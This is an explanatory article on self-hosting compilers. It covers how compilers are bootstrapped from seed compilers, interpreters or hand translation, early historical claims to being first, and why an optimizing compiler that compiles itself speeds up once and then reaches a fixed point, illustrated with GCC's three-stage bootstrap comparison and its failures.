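# Self-hosting compilers and why compiling themselves speeds them up only once

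## What a compiler does, and what it means for one to compile itself

A compiler is a program that translates other programs from the text people write into instructions a computer can carry out. A self-hosting compiler is written in the language it translates, so it can translate its own text. Such compilers are old and common. Arbore, in *How much does a compiler cost*, identifies the first as NELIAC, which Harry Huskey wrote in 1958 in the ALGOL-like language that it compiled. Most compilers in serious use also optimize, which means they rewrite a program during translation so that it runs faster or needs less memory. An optimizing compiler that can translate itself can therefore make itself faster, but only once, because a second translation produces the same compiler. The reasons for this are relevant to other processes in which a tool works on itself.

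### Source code, machine code, and two ways between them

A processor executes machine code, a string of numbers in which each short group stands for one small operation. On the x86 processors found in most PCs, the two bytes ff c1 (in hexadecimal) add one to a storage slot called ecx. Programmers in the early 1950s wrote machine code or assembly language, which gives each operation a short name but otherwise changes little. Today, programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C, Python or OCaml, with named quantities, formulas and loops.

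A compiler translates source code but does not run it. The user runs the output separately, and can do so any number of times without the compiler. An interpreter executes the source code directly. *A Map of the Territory*, a chapter of the textbook *Crafting Interpreters*, gives GCC and Clang, two widely used C compilers, as clear examples of compilers, and older versions of the standard Ruby implementation as a clear example of an interpreter. Many systems combine the two approaches. CPython, the usual implementation of Python, first compiles a program into a compact internal code and then interprets that code.

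*Compiler design*, the working notes for an experimental language called Stroscot, puts both ideas into equations, and they are worth having. Write run(p, d) for the result of running program p on input d. Then an interpreter i and a compiler c are programs for which

```
run(i, (p, d))     =  run(p, d)
run(run(c, p), d)  =  run(p, d)
```

In the first line, the interpreter takes the program and its input together and produces the answer. In the second, the inner run(c, p) runs the compiler on p and produces another program, which gives the same result on d as p would. In the notes, a crash or a run that never ends also counts as a result, so a correct compiler has to preserve those as well as the right answers. In the second equation, p can be any program written in a language that c can read, including a compiler.

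### The three languages of a compiler

In the short 2017 textbook *Write Your Own Compiler*, Holm distinguishes three languages that are easy to confuse. A compiler reads the source language, emits the target language, and is itself written in the implementation language. Three real compilers show how freely these languages can vary.

| Compiler | Reads | Emits | Written in |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3X9 | T3X9 | 386 machine code | T3X9 |
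| Cfront | C++ | C | C++ |
| Claude's C compiler | C | x86, ARM and RISC-V code | Rust |

T3X9 is the small teaching language from Holm's book. Cfront, an early C++ compiler, produced C code, which a C compiler then had to compile. The last row comes from early 2026, when a researcher at the AI company Anthropic had 16 copies of its Claude model write a C compiler from scratch. Carlini describes the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*.

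Holm calls a compiler self-hosting when the first and last of those columns match, which means it can compile itself. T3X9 and Cfront meet this condition. Claude's compiler, from Anthropic's experiment, does not, because it compiles C but is written in Rust. Size and power don't determine whether a compiler is self-hosting. Claude's has 100,000 lines and can build the Linux kernel, while Holm's has fewer than 1,600 lines, occupies about 32 kilobytes once compiled, and can compile itself.

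A compiler written in the language it compiles poses a chicken-and-egg problem. In *Bootstrapping*, a Cambridge lecture, Yallop (2024) asks students what compiled the OCaml compiler, since it is itself an OCaml program. Some other compiler or interpreter has to compile or run the first version, and the builders then proceed in stages.

### Making a program faster without changing what it does

Here is a three-line program that converts a list of prices from one currency to another.

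```
for each price in prices:
    rate = dollars / euros
    print price * rate
```

The second line does the same division on every trip round the loop, since neither dollars nor euros changes along the way. For a thousand prices that makes a thousand divisions, of which 999 are wasted. An optimizing compiler can emit code as though the programmer had written this instead:

```
rate = dollars / euros
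for each price in prices:
    print price * rate
```

Compiler writers call this loop-invariant code motion. The new version prints exactly what the old one printed and does less work on the way.

The two versions behave almost identically, but they differ if the list is empty and euros is zero. The original skips the loop, so it never divides and finishes without an error, while the rewritten version divides by zero before reaching the loop. A well-designed compiler prevents this by adding a test so that the division happens only if there is at least one price. Even this three-line example needs such a test, and production compilers apply many rewrites to programs of millions of lines.

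It follows from the equations above that optimizations must be *meaning-preserving*. *Compiler design* defines two programs as equal when they give the same result on every possible input. A change is meaning-preserving if the programs before and after it are equal in this sense and differ only in the time or memory they use. *Crafting Interpreters* describes optimization the same way, as replacing a program with one that has the same semantics (meaning) but a more efficient implementation. Its example is a formula made entirely of constants, which the compiler can work out once during translation and replace with the answer.

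Real languages allow some variation in what counts as the same result. A rule reproduced in *Compiler design* lets an optimizer change digits beyond a number's stated precision and the order in which a program detects certain errors. But a compiler may not replace a slow sorting method with one that sorts differently, or drop a feature nobody uses, even if that would improve the program. The programmer decides what the program computes, and the optimizer may change only how efficiently the program computes it.

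Since the change has to be safe on every input, much depends on what the compiler can prove. *Loop-Invariant Code Motion* (Godbolt, 2025) describes a loop that counts the characters in a text that fall within some range, where the source code fetches the range again for each character. Clang moved the fetch out of the loop. GCC, given the same source and an explicit promise that the result depended only on the inputs, left the fetch in the loop and performed it twice per character.

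The second case is a loop that looks for an exclamation mark and checks the length of the text on every iteration. GCC measured the length once, before the loop. In *When LICM fails us*, Godbolt added a line that counted comparisons, and GCC went back to measuring the length on every iteration. C++ allows a pointer to characters to refer to any memory, so the compiler couldn't prove that incrementing the counter left the text unchanged. With 10,000 characters and no exclamation mark, the program now measures the whole text about 10,000 times. Godbolt hoped that a character type without this special rule would fix the problem, but GCC, Clang and Microsoft's compiler all still failed to move the call out of the loop in the code he tried.

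So an optimizer can miss a speedup because no proof of safety exists, or because its developers never gave it the means to find the proof. In both cases its output is correct but slower than it might have been. Two compilers can both translate the same language correctly and still emit quite different machine code for the same program.

### Compilation speed and code quality

"A fast compiler" can mean one that translates efficiently or one whose translated programs run efficiently. A 2022 set of course notes, also called *Bootstrapping*, distinguishes the two. Here, *compilation speed* means how quickly a compiler does its own work, and *code quality* means how fast or small its output is. Each can be good or bad, and all four combinations listed in the notes are possible.

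A compiler that produces faster programs usually takes longer to run, because finding better code takes time. GNAT, GCC's compiler for the Ada language, leaves optimization off by default. According to GCC's *Optimization Levels*, that setting gives the fastest compilation but programs that are "considerably larger and slower", while full optimization gives highly optimized code but the slowest compilation. *Optimization Levels* also warns against routinely using the most aggressive setting, since it often produces bigger programs that may run more slowly than those compiled at the setting below.

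*TPDE* (Schwarz, Kamm and Engelke, 2025) compares a new back-end, the last part of a compiler, which produces the machine code, with the one in LLVM, the toolkit underneath Clang and the compilers for Rust and Swift. The new back-end analyses the program once and then generates code in a single pass, choosing instructions and storage slots as it goes, so it can't easily revise an earlier choice in light of a later one. LLVM's back-end goes over the code repeatedly and revises a good deal of it. On a standard set of benchmark programs, with LLVM at its first level of optimization, the new back-end was about 86 times faster on an x86 machine and 80 times faster on an ARM one, but the programs it produced took 1.54 and 1.77 times as long to run as LLVM's.

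LLVM's, then, is the slow compiler that emits fast code, and TPDE is the fast one that emits slow code. Which is preferable depends on how long the result will run. Take the x86 averages and a program on which LLVM's back-end spends 8.6 seconds and TPDE a tenth of a second. If the well-optimized version of that program runs for more than about 16 seconds in total, the slow compiler has already paid for itself. A database that compiles each query, runs it for an instant and throws it away will want the quick one. (The figures of 86 and 80 cover the back-end alone. When Schwarz and colleagues timed entire compilations of unoptimized code, reading and analysing the source took up most of the time, and switching back-ends made the whole job only 17 percent faster.)

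A compiler's own speed and the efficiency of the code it emits are separate properties, even though there is a trade-off between them. Carlini assigned one agent to speed up the Claude compiler and another to make it emit efficient code, and a programmer could succeed completely at either task without making any progress on the other. The second task went badly. With every optimization enabled, the compiler's output was less efficient than GCC's with every optimization disabled.

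### The compiler as its own input

To describe what happens when a compiler compiles itself, let S be the compiler's source code, considered as text, and let M(S) be the function from programs to machine code that S describes. For any program P in the source language, M(S)(P) is the machine code that S specifies for P. This assumes that the same P always yields the same output.

S and M(S) are both distinct from the executable file on disk. For Holm's compiler, S is the text of under 1,600 lines. M(S) is the abstract mapping from every T3X9 program to its 386 translation, and it has no size or running time. The 32-kilobyte file is one program that computes M(S). There could be others, such as a slow one that a poor compiler made from S or a fast one that a good compiler made. A person could also compute M(S)(P) by hand, following S line by line. This would be very slow, but the code quality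 would be the same, because code quality is a property of M(S), whereas compilation speed depends on how the mapping is computed.

When one compiler compiles another, however, the better the code the first emits, the faster the second compiles programs. An exercise in the *Bootstrapping* notes has students compile one compiler with another and explain how the efficiency of the two is related.

A self-hosting compiler can also compile itself. Its source, S, is written in the language that S describes how to translate, so M(S) can be applied to S. The result, M(S)(S), is the machine code that S specifies for its own text. If M(S) includes optimizations, that machine code should be a faster compiler than one that a crude translator produced from the same S.

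Suppose a compiler takes 100 seconds to compile itself, and optimizing its own code cuts its running time by a fifth every time. It would take 80 seconds after one round, 64 after two, and about 11 after ten. After fifty rounds it would take less than two thousandths of a second, without any new ideas from programmers. If each round also made the compiler better at optimizing, the cut would grow from a fifth to a quarter to a third.

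In practice, a self-hosting optimizing compiler that repeatedly compiles its own source, S, gets faster once and then reaches a fixed point, a compiler that reproduces itself exactly. People have run such compilers on themselves for decades, and none has kept getting faster. Repeated gains might seem possible because optimizers make programs faster, a compiler is a program, and each round produces an optimizing compiler that can compile S again.

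## How a compiler comes to compile itself

A *seed compiler* is the existing compiler or interpreter that translates or runs a new compiler's source, S, for the first time. *Bootstrapping* is the staged process that leads from the seed to a compiler that can compile itself. Once the new compiler works, its builders no longer need the seed. Seeds have included an interpreter for the same language, a small compiler written in another language, and the same compiler already running on a second computer. A person can also translate S by hand.

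### Running the compiler in an interpreter

Around 1962, Timothy Hart and Michael Levin wrote a compiler at MIT for Lisp, a language in which programs and data both take the form of nested lists. A Lisp interpreter was already in use there, which made it easier to start, so they wrote the compiler in Lisp.

1. They loaded S into the interpreter, which could then run the compiler, though slowly.
2. They gave the running compiler S as its input.
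3. They saved the machine code that came out and put it on the standard tape for users.

The equation for interpreters, run(i, (p, d)) = run(p, d), covers this procedure if S is both the program and the data:

```
run(i, (S, S))  =  run(S, S)  =  M(S)(S)
```

Interpreting S once, with its own text as input, therefore produces the machine code that S specifies for that text. Hart and Levin announced the result in a memo quoted in Olsen's *The First Lisp Compiler*, calling theirs the first compiler "that has ever compiled itself by being executed interpretively".

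The compiler was small, a little over 300 lines in the copy Olsen examined. The user gave it a list of function names, and it replaced each function's definition with machine code, one function at a time. Compiled and interpreted functions could call each other. The first time a program called a compiled function, a linking routine overwrote the call with a direct jump to the machine code. So as the compiler worked through the list of its own functions, more and more of it would have run as machine code, at about forty times the interpreter's speed.

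This route works only if a program behaves the same way interpreted and compiled, and in Lisp that was not always so. The interpreter kept all variables in one list of names and values, so a function could read a variable that belonged to its caller. Compiled code kept values in numbered slots on a stack, where another function could not look them up by name. A programmer who wanted other functions to be able to read a variable had to declare it "special". Hart and Levin's compiler relied on several such variables, including one that recorded what the machine's main register would contain at each point in the emitted code. If a declaration had been missing, the compiler could have run correctly in the interpreter and failed once compiled.

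*The Compiler in LISP*, an unsigned memo from about 1959, describes an earlier plan, for a Lisp compiler, that dealt with a larger mismatch. The language's conventions had changed, but the interpreter, dating from May, still followed the old ones. Version A of the compiler was written in the old conventions but designed to accept programs in the new ones. A mechanical substitution would then turn the text of version A into version B, the same compiler written in the new conventions. Finally, version A, running in the May interpreter, would compile version B, so the interpreter would never have to understand the new conventions.

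According to *Portable LISP Compiler* (Griss and Hearn, 1980), Lisp implementers usually wrote an interpreter first and a compiler later, and most of the compilers were written in Lisp.

### A small first compiler in another language

Many new languages have no interpreter, so their designers write the first compiler in a language that already has a compiler. Graydon Hoare wrote the first compiler for Rust in OCaml. He and his colleagues then wrote a second one in Rust and compiled it with the first. By 2011 the second compiler could compile itself, and they then abandoned the OCaml version.

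NELIAC seems to have started in a similar way, on the M-460, a military computer at the US Navy's electronics laboratory in San Diego. According to Arbore, its builders used a small bootstrap compiler written in assembly language. In *Machine Independence in Compiling* (1962), Huskey wrote that the NELIAC translator had "always been written" in its own language, but he did not describe how the first copy came to run. *A NELIAC-generated 7090-1401 compiler* (1961) is consistent with Arbore's account. It attributes every NELIAC system except the first to a bootstrap process.

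A seed compiler can be very crude, because it has to translate only one program, S. It can leave out optimization, helpful error messages and every language feature that S does not use, and it can take hours to run, but it must translate S correctly. The result is a compiler that follows the rules in S but runs slowly, because the seed generated its machine code. The builders can then compile S with this compiler to get a second one, whose own machine code is generated by the rules in S. Hart and Levin got that version directly because they used an interpreter, which emits no machine code of its own.

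From there the language can grow. Suppose it has `while` loops and the author wants to add `for` loops.

1. The author adds code to S that translates `for` loops, and writes that code using only `while`.
2. The existing compiler translates the new S. The result is a compiler that understands `for`.
3. The author can now use `for` anywhere in S.

After the third step, the old compiler can no longer translate S. Each version depends on the one before it, and the chain can be long. Someone who had only Hoare's Rust compiler, which was written in OCaml, would have to build many intermediate versions, one after another, to get today's Rust compiler.

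### Translation by hand

A person with paper can do the interpreter's job in run(i, (S, S)) by tracking every variable and writing down what the compiler would print. The result is again M(S)(S).

According to a well-known story, Doug McIlroy of Bell Labs compiled a compiler by hand around 1970. The compiler was for TMG, a language that McIlroy's *A Manual for the Tmg Compiler-writing Language* describes as intended especially for writing translators. *Compiling a Piece of Paper* retells the story from an interview with Ken Thompson. In this version, McIlroy wrote the TMG compiler in TMG on paper, ran it on its own text by hand, and typed the resulting machine code into the PDP-7, the small computer on which Thompson had begun Unix.

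McIlroy remembered it differently. In *TMG and B*, McIlroy (2014) recalled that he wrote "a bare-bones interpreter" in PDP-7 assembly language and then extended the language in stages. Dennis Ritchie, who created C and worked alongside McIlroy and Thompson, agrees in *bringing up the fist C compiler* (2002) that TMG began in assembly language and was then bootstrapped into itself. He adds that TMG ran as an interpreter for an abstract machine, which means that the compiler emitted instructions for an imaginary computer and an assembly-language program carried them out. Somebody still had to translate the compiler written in TMG into those instructions the first time. McIlroy may have done that by hand, which would make Thompson's story partly right, but neither he nor Ritchie mentions it.

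The evidence is firmer for a simpler kind of hand translation, in which the programmer reads the source and writes equivalent code using judgment rather than simulating the compiler's rules. Donald Knuth bootstrapped his WEB system this way. TMG had reached Bell Labs through similar work. Bob McClure had written it in machine language for the CDC 1604 computer, and he sent McIlroy coding sheets he had converted by hand for the IBM 7090. McIlroy remembered the debugging as odd, because he could trust the program's logic but not the individual instructions. The 7090 had two similar instructions for loading its main register, and McClure had sometimes picked the wrong one.

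Translating S into machine code by judgment is quicker than simulating a compiler, which *The Compiler in LISP* calls "extremely tedious" for so large a program. But the result depends on the programmer's choices, so the builders have to compile S again to get the code that S specifies.

TMG may then have served as a seed in its turn. McIlroy believed that it played a part in the origin of B, the language from which C developed, and Ritchie recalled that C came to the PDP-11, the PDP-7's successor at Bell Labs, by way of B. (Kelly, in *Bootstrapping compilers*, a set of lecture slides, has Ritchie writing the first C compiler in assembly language by hand. Ritchie's own account is better evidence.)

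### Moving a compiler to a new machine

Once a self-hosting compiler runs on one computer, that computer can produce a version for another. Keeping track of the steps is awkward, because each compiler involved has its own three languages. Compiler writers use T-diagrams for this. The source and target languages go on the crossbar of a T and the implementation language goes at the foot:

```
   source --> target
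          |
    implementation
```

A computer can run a compiler directly only if the language at the foot of the compiler's diagram is that computer's machine code. Compiler Y can translate compiler X only if the language at the foot of X's diagram is Y's source language. The translation replaces that language with Y's target language and leaves the crossbar of X's diagram unchanged.

NELIAC's move from the M-460 to the CDC 1604 shows the rules at work. Masterson (1960), in *Compilation for two computers with NELIAC*, describes the port, which took two compilations. Write N for the NELIAC language, and 460 and 1604 for the machine codes of the two computers. At the start, the builders had a source text and a working program:

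```
     N --> 460              N --> 460
         |                      |
         N                     460

    source text          working program
```

First they edited the source text. They rewrote the command generators, the parts that emit machine instructions, to emit instructions for the 1604. This gave them a compiler from N to 1604, written in N, which neither computer could run yet. Then they compiled it twice on the M-460:

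```
Step 1
  N --> 1604                  N --> 460             N --> 1604
      |        compiled by        |       gives         |
      N                          460                   460

Step 2
  N --> 1604                  N --> 1604            N --> 1604
      |        compiled by        |       gives         |
      N                          460                   1604
```

Step 1 produced a *cross-compiler*, which runs on one kind of machine and emits code for another. This one ran on the M-460 and emitted code for the 1604. In step 2, the builders used it to compile the same source text they had compiled in step 1. The result was a compiler in 1604 machine code, which they could run on the 1604. From then on, the 1604 could compile NELIAC programs, including later versions of the NELIAC compiler, without the M-460.

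Kelly gives a present-day example of the same two steps, moving the Clang compiler from x86 processors to RISC-V. Programmers write a new back-end, compile Clang with the existing x86 version to get a cross-compiler, and then compile Clang again with the cross-compiler.

The compilations are easy compared with adapting the compiler to a new machine. Huskey estimated that setting up NELIAC on a new computer could take one person six months. Most of that time would go to the command generators, and sometimes the compiler's logic would need work too if the new machine was different enough. The move from the M-460 to the Datatron 220 required some work by hand because the M-460 was a binary machine, while the Datatron stored decimal digits and gave programs no access to individual bits.

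As a remedy, Huskey proposed writing the translator in a very small part of ALGOL, with only whole-number variables, no multiplication, division or parentheses, and procedures without arguments. A translator for such a simple language could look up the machine instructions in tables. To move it to another machine, a programmer would replace the tables and write two short procedures by hand, one to read a line of input and one to print a line of output.

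Bell Labs once moved TMG to a GE 635 computer without compiling anything. Clem Pease defined every IBM 7090 instruction as a short sequence of 635 instructions, so the old program could run almost unchanged. It ran slowly because a single 7090 instruction sometimes needed many 635 instructions. Even so, a compiler the lab wrote in this version of TMG was used by a large operating-system project for a couple of years.

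### Which compiler was the first to compile itself

Four compilers have some claim to be the first, and the answer depends on what counts as a compiler compiling itself.

| Compiler | Date | Written in its own language? | Run on its own source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Böhm's | 1951 | Yes | Apparently not |
| NELIAC | 1958 | Yes | Yes |
| RUNCIBLE | 1958 | At least the part that translates expressions | Unclear |
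| Hart and Levin's | About 1962 | Yes | Yes, in an interpreter |

Corrado Böhm designed a language, a machine and a compiler for his doctoral thesis in Zurich. Knuth and Trabb Pardo (1976), in *The Early Development of Programming Languages*, credit him with the first compiler defined in its own language. It had 130 statements, 16 of them for a loading routine. They call Alick Glennie's AUTOCODE of 1952 the first "real" compiler, meaning one that people actually implemented and used, which implies that Böhm's had never run. The blog post *The first compiler was implemented in itself* instead calls Böhm's the first actual compiler, as opposed to "a paper exercise", but gives no evidence that anyone ran it at the time.

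Knuth and Trabb Pardo found a bug that supports their reading. Böhm's compiler mishandled a left parenthesis after an operator, and they had to add a statement to fix it. In their example of his language, every conditional jump contains that combination. If Böhm's compiler used the same kind of jump, trying to run it on its own source would probably have exposed the bug at once.

Sestoft (2014) dates RUNCIBLE, a compiler for the IBM 650, to December 1958 and attributes it to Knuth. It extended an earlier compiler called IT. Olsen suggests it as a possible rival to Hart and Levin's compiler because Knuth wrote its method for translating expressions in RUNCIBLE itself. An expression translator is a large part of an early compiler but not all of it, and Olsen does not mention Knuth running the translator on its own text.

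NELIAC has a stronger claim, because Huskey reported that its builders kept the whole system in NELIAC source form and could recompile it on each computer it ran on. Hart and Levin's claim doesn't conflict with this, since they claimed only to be the first to do it by way of an interpreter. Böhm was first by about seven years if a compiler only has to be written in its own language, but NELIAC has the best claim of the four if the compiler must also have translated its own source on a real computer. Only the second standard matters for speed, because a compiler has to compile its own source before it can become faster.

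### Why authors want a self-hosting compiler

The early authors gave ease of revision, more than speed, as their reason for writing a compiler in its own language. Huskey noted that anyone who could program in NELIAC could change the NELIAC compiler, and that the punched cards holding its source also served as up-to-date documentation. *The Compiler in LISP* gives a similar reason for choosing Lisp over assembly language: its author found large changes easier to make.

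*Robert Brayton (1933-2025) and the first Lisp compiler* recounts that Brayton wrote the first Lisp compiler in assembly language between 1958 and 1961. Klim Maling wrote another in Lisp during the same period, but the project apparently dropped it on the argument that a compiler in assembly language would obviously be faster. After Brayton left MIT, his compiler proved hard to maintain. The project distributed its next major version, Lisp 1.5, with a compiler that Hart and Levin had written in Lisp. The argument from speed was weaker than it looked, because a compiler written in Lisp can compile itself and then also run as machine code.

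Self-hosting rarely leaves a project with only one language to maintain. Brooks, Gabriel and Steele write in *Lisp-in-Lisp* that, until shortly before their paper, every Lisp system had needed either a fairly large core in assembly language or extensive support in microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor. They wrote almost all of their own system in Lisp. In Huskey's small ALGOL, only the two procedures for input and output would have needed another language.

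A self-hosting compiler also benefits from its own optimizations. At Bell Labs, the B compiler kept outgrowing the PDP-11's small memory. McIlroy recalled that its developers also had an interpreted version, which could exceed the limit by keeping part of itself on disk. They would add a new optimization to the compiler's source and use the interpreted version to translate it. The optimization made the source longer but the machine code short enough to fit in memory again. They did this several times, and each time they had to think of another optimization.

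A self-hosting compiler's source is of little use without a working copy of the compiler. In another message from 2014, McIlroy wrote that he had what looked like a complete listing of TMG for the PDP-11, but that nobody could use it without a compiled copy. Both the source and the compiled form of the older PDP-7 compiler are lost. A programmer who posts as philbudne worked backwards from the surviving support routines and wrote a replacement, which compiles itself. TMG also had few users. According to Ritchie, when Bell Labs moved to the PDP-11, TMG itself was the only program still using TMG, and at first nobody ported it.

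Finally, a self-hosting compiler gives its developers a large test program that they always have at hand. A compiler reads text, builds tables, follows complicated chains of conditions and produces long outputs, so its source uses much of the language it compiles. If the developers introduce a mistake in how it translates a construct that its own source uses, the next compiler they build with it may crash or emit wrong code. They can also check for subtler faults by compiling the source again with the new compiler and comparing the two results byte by byte, as GCC's standard three-stage build does.

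## Why repeated self-compilation reaches a fixed point

Suppose a team has a seed compiler and S, the source of a new compiler with a better optimizer. The team builds three compilers in turn:

```
stage 1  =  run(seed, S)
stage 2  =  run(stage 1, S)
stage 3  =  run(stage 2, S)
```

The input is S each time, and only the program doing the translation changes.

Like any compiler fresh from its seed, stage 1 follows the rules in S but runs on machine code of the seed's quality. The equation for compilers, run(run(c, p), d) = run(p, d), shows why it follows those rules. Put the seed for c, S for p and any program P for d:

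```
run(stage 1, P)  =  run(run(seed, S), P)  =  run(S, P)  =  M(S)(P)
```

Stage 1 therefore compiles every program P to the machine code that S specifies, with all the new optimizations. When P is S itself, the output is M(S)(S), which is stage 2.

If the rules in S are right, stage 1 is a correct compiler, and stage 2 is therefore another correct translation of S. The same equation, with stage 1 in place of the seed, gives run(stage 2, P) = M(S)(P). Stage 1 and stage 2 are different files, and stage 2 may run much faster, but for any given input they produce the same output. Now give S to both:

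```
stage 2  =  run(stage 1, S)  =  M(S)(S)
stage 3  =  run(stage 2, S)  =  M(S)(S)
```

Stage 3 is identical to stage 2, byte for byte. Using stage 3 to compile the compiler's source, S, therefore produces the same program again as stage 4, so the process has reached a fixed point.

If compiling itself cuts a compiler's self-compilation time from 100 seconds to 80, repeating the process won't cut it to 64 and then 51. The drop to 80 seconds comes from translating S well instead of crudely. The next round starts from S again, not from the 80-second machine code, so the optimizer makes the same improvements to the same text and produces the same 80-second compiler. Later rounds don't make the compiler better at optimizing either, because stage 2 applies exactly the same rules as stage 1 and only finishes sooner.

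The argument does not depend on the quality of the optimizer, so a compiler that emits poor code also reaches its fixed point at stage 2.

### An example in seconds

Suppose the old compiler takes 100 seconds to compile S. The new optimizer in S makes programs run 1.3 times as fast but adds 10 percent to the work of compiling. Assume the optimizer speeds up the compiler as much as it does other programs.

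| Compiler | Optimizer it applies | Its own machine code | Time to compile S | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old compiler (seed) | Old | Old quality | 100 seconds | Stage 1 |
| Stage 1 | New | Old quality | 110 seconds | Stage 2 |
| Stage 2 | New | New quality | 84.6 seconds | Stage 3, identical to stage 2 |
| Stage 3 | New | New quality | 84.6 seconds | Stage 4, identical to stage 2 |

Stage 1 does the new optimizer's extra work, but its own code is no faster because the old compiler generated it. Anyone who timed only stage 1 would conclude that the new optimizer had made the compiler 10 percent slower. Stage 2 does the same work in code that runs 1.3 times as fast, so the time falls from 110 seconds to 84.6. If each round brought another speedup of 1.3, stage 3 would take 65.1 seconds and stage 4 would take 50.1.

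Users' programs run 1.3 times as fast when compiled with stage 1, and compiling them with stage 2 or stage 20 gives the same speed. All these compilers produce the same output from the same source, so the quality of the generated code changes only at stage 1. The compiler's own speed stops changing one step later, at stage 2.

The final time can also be worse than the original. If the optimizer adds a fraction w to the work and makes code s times as fast, a job that took T seconds ends up taking T × (1 + w) / s. With the same 10 percent of extra work and a speedup of only 1.05, the compiler's time would go from 100 seconds to 104.8 and stay there. Its developers might still keep the optimizer because it speeds up other people's programs.

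### The seed drops out

The formula M(S)(S) contains no term for the seed, so two teams that start from different seeds should get the same stage 2, even though their stage 1 compilers will differ, perhaps greatly in speed.

A user raised this point on a GCC mailing list in 1999. He had used an old GCC to build one release of EGCS, a variant of GCC, then used that release to build the next, and so on. Each release fixed bugs in the one before, but he worried that the old bugs had left bad code in every later compiler. The reply, in GCC's *How to avoid cumulative errors in building compiler?*, was that the bad code had not carried over, because the new compiler immediately compiles itself and nobody keeps using the version that the old compiler built. On Sun computers, according to the reply, builders got exactly the same GCC binary whether they started with Sun's C compiler or an earlier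 GCC. The only exceptions it mentions are the timestamps in some files and the effect of different compiler options.

The reply holds if the old compiler's bugs did not affect its translation of S. If one did, stage 1 could misbehave, and stage 2 might not be M(S)(S).

### How GCC checks for the fixed point

GCC's standard build checks whether the compiler has reached a fixed point. According to GCC's *Makefile Targets*, the build compiles GCC three times. Stage 1 uses the compiler already on the machine, stage 2 uses the stage 1 compiler, and stage 3 uses the stage 2 compiler. The build then compares the object files from stages 2 and 3, which hold the machine code for individual pieces of the source before the build joins them into a complete program.

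The third compilation doesn't make the compiler any faster. In the example above, it would take another 84.6 seconds and produce a compiler the team already had. Its purpose is to let the team compare its output with that of the second compilation. The `bootstrap2` option skips the third compilation and the comparison.

Comparing stages 1 and 2 would be useless, because different compilers generated their machine code and the two should differ. In GCC, they also differ because the build compiles stage 1 without optimization by default when the seed is itself a version of GCC. GCC's installation guide notes that optimizing stage 1 would shorten the build but raise the risk that a buggy seed miscompiles it. As the derivation shows, an unoptimized stage 1 lengthens the build but does not change stage 2.

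If stages 2 and 3 differ, then stages 1 and 2 emitted different machine code for the same source. Both should compute M(S), so at least one is wrong. According to the installation guide, a mismatch normally means the stage 2 compiler has compiled GCC incorrectly, and builders should investigate and report it as a potentially serious bug. Stage 1 may have caused the problem by mistranslating part of S, in which case stage 2 contains the error, but it first becomes visible in stage 3.

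The check is attractive because nobody has to know the right answer in advance. Testing a compiler on an ordinary program requires someone to work out what the program should do. Here the two outputs only have to agree. (Some faults affect both stages equally and so survive the comparison.)

By default, on systems that allow it, the build compiles stage 2 without debugging information, the records that let a programmer match machine code to lines of source, and compiles stage 3 with it. It strips those records from stage 3 before comparing the two stages, so a match also shows that asking for debugging information did not change the program itself. On a few systems, object files always appear different, so builders have to turn the comparison off.

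### What the derivation assumes

The derivation holds only if the seed and the rules in S both translate S correctly. The compiler's output must also depend only on its input, not on random choices, and the compiler must have no time limit. Each of these conditions can fail, and GCC's bug reports include examples of several.

If the seed mistranslates S, stage 1 might crash while compiling S and never produce stage 2. It might instead emit code that is correct but different from what S specifies, perhaps because it skips an optimization. Stage 2 then behaves as M(S) but is not M(S)(S). Stage 3 is the first compiler with the right machine code, and stage 4 matches it, so compilation reaches the fixed point one round late. For seeds that mistranslate stage 1, GCC's guide suggests choosing compiler options that avoid the miscompiled parts or running `bootstrap4`, which adds a stage.

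*Bootstrap compare-debug fail after r15-580-gf3e5f4c58591f5* (Sandoe, 2024) reports a GCC bug in which stages 2 and 3 differed in one object file, from the part of GCC that handles the D language. The visible difference was one number in an internal table, which was 154 when the stage 1 compiler produced the file and 155 when the stage 2 or stage 3 compiler did. Richard Biener, a GCC developer, found that the two versions diverged very early in the compilation, where one contained an extra temporary variable. He suspected that stage 1 had mistranslated stage 2. Because the stage 2 and stage 3 compilers produced the same version of this file, a comparison one stage later would have matched, but that match would not have ruled out an error by stage 1.

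A compiler that makes random choices, such as between two instruction orders that seem equally good, may never reproduce itself exactly. Stage 3 would then differ from stage 2, and stage 4 from both. But repeated compilation would still not produce a series of gains, because every round would draw from the same set of possible translations of S. Compilation times would vary around one level.

Two files can differ without either being wrong. Liu (2025) reported to the Linux distribution Gentoo that the comparison had failed after building GCC 14.2 with Clang as the seed. In the part of the machine code that Liu posted, two neighbouring instructions had changed places. Each copied a value between processor registers, and because the four registers were all different, the order did not affect the result. Nobody in the discussion identified the cause. The comparison should still have failed,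 because two compilers that both compute M(S) would have put the instructions in the same order.

### A comparison failure caused by leftover memory

The assumption that output depends only on input is easy to break by accident. Edelsohn (2020), in *AIX Bootstrap failure with DWARF debug changes*, reported that GCC's development version had stopped passing the comparison on AIX, IBM's version of Unix, because the debugging information differed between stages 2 and 3. The failure remained after Edelsohn removed the obvious suspect, a recent change to debugging information. Sergei Trofimovich then saw the same failure on Linux, so the cause was not specific to AIX.

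Edelsohn built successive revisions of GCC and found that revision 2446 passed and revision 2447 failed. Revision 2447 had changed the part of the compiler that works out where each variable's value is at each point in a program, so that a debugger can find it. Trofimovich ran the compiler under Valgrind, a tool that monitors how a program uses memory, and found that the same part was making a decision based on memory it had reserved but never filled in. He reduced the source that triggered the fault to a single function with three nested loops, and wrote a patch that seemed to fix it.

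Memory that a program has reserved but not filled holds whatever was there before. The compiler was therefore reading unintended input in addition to the source. Stage 1 and stage 2 have different machine code and can leave different values in memory, so they can make different decisions about the same line of source. Edelsohn first thought the output looked like the result of an unstable sort, which can change the order of equal items.

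Other extra inputs, such as the options that builders give a compiler, are deliberate. GCC's build turns off some of the compiler's internal self-checks while building stage 2 and turns them on for stage 3, on the assumption that checking does not change the code. Brunk (2025), in *sys-devel/gcc-15.1.0*, reported a failed comparison while upgrading to GCC 15.1 on Gentoo. Sam James, a Gentoo developer, reproduced a similar failure. The comparison passed when he turned the checks on for both stages, so they were apparently affecting the code. James later suspected that he had found a separate bug from Brunk's, which was still open at the report's last update. Brunk got GCC to build by switching off link-time optimization, in which the compiler optimizes across the separate pieces of a program as it joins them.

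A compiler can also take measurements of how a program ran as a second input, and the derivation then applies only if those measurements stay the same.

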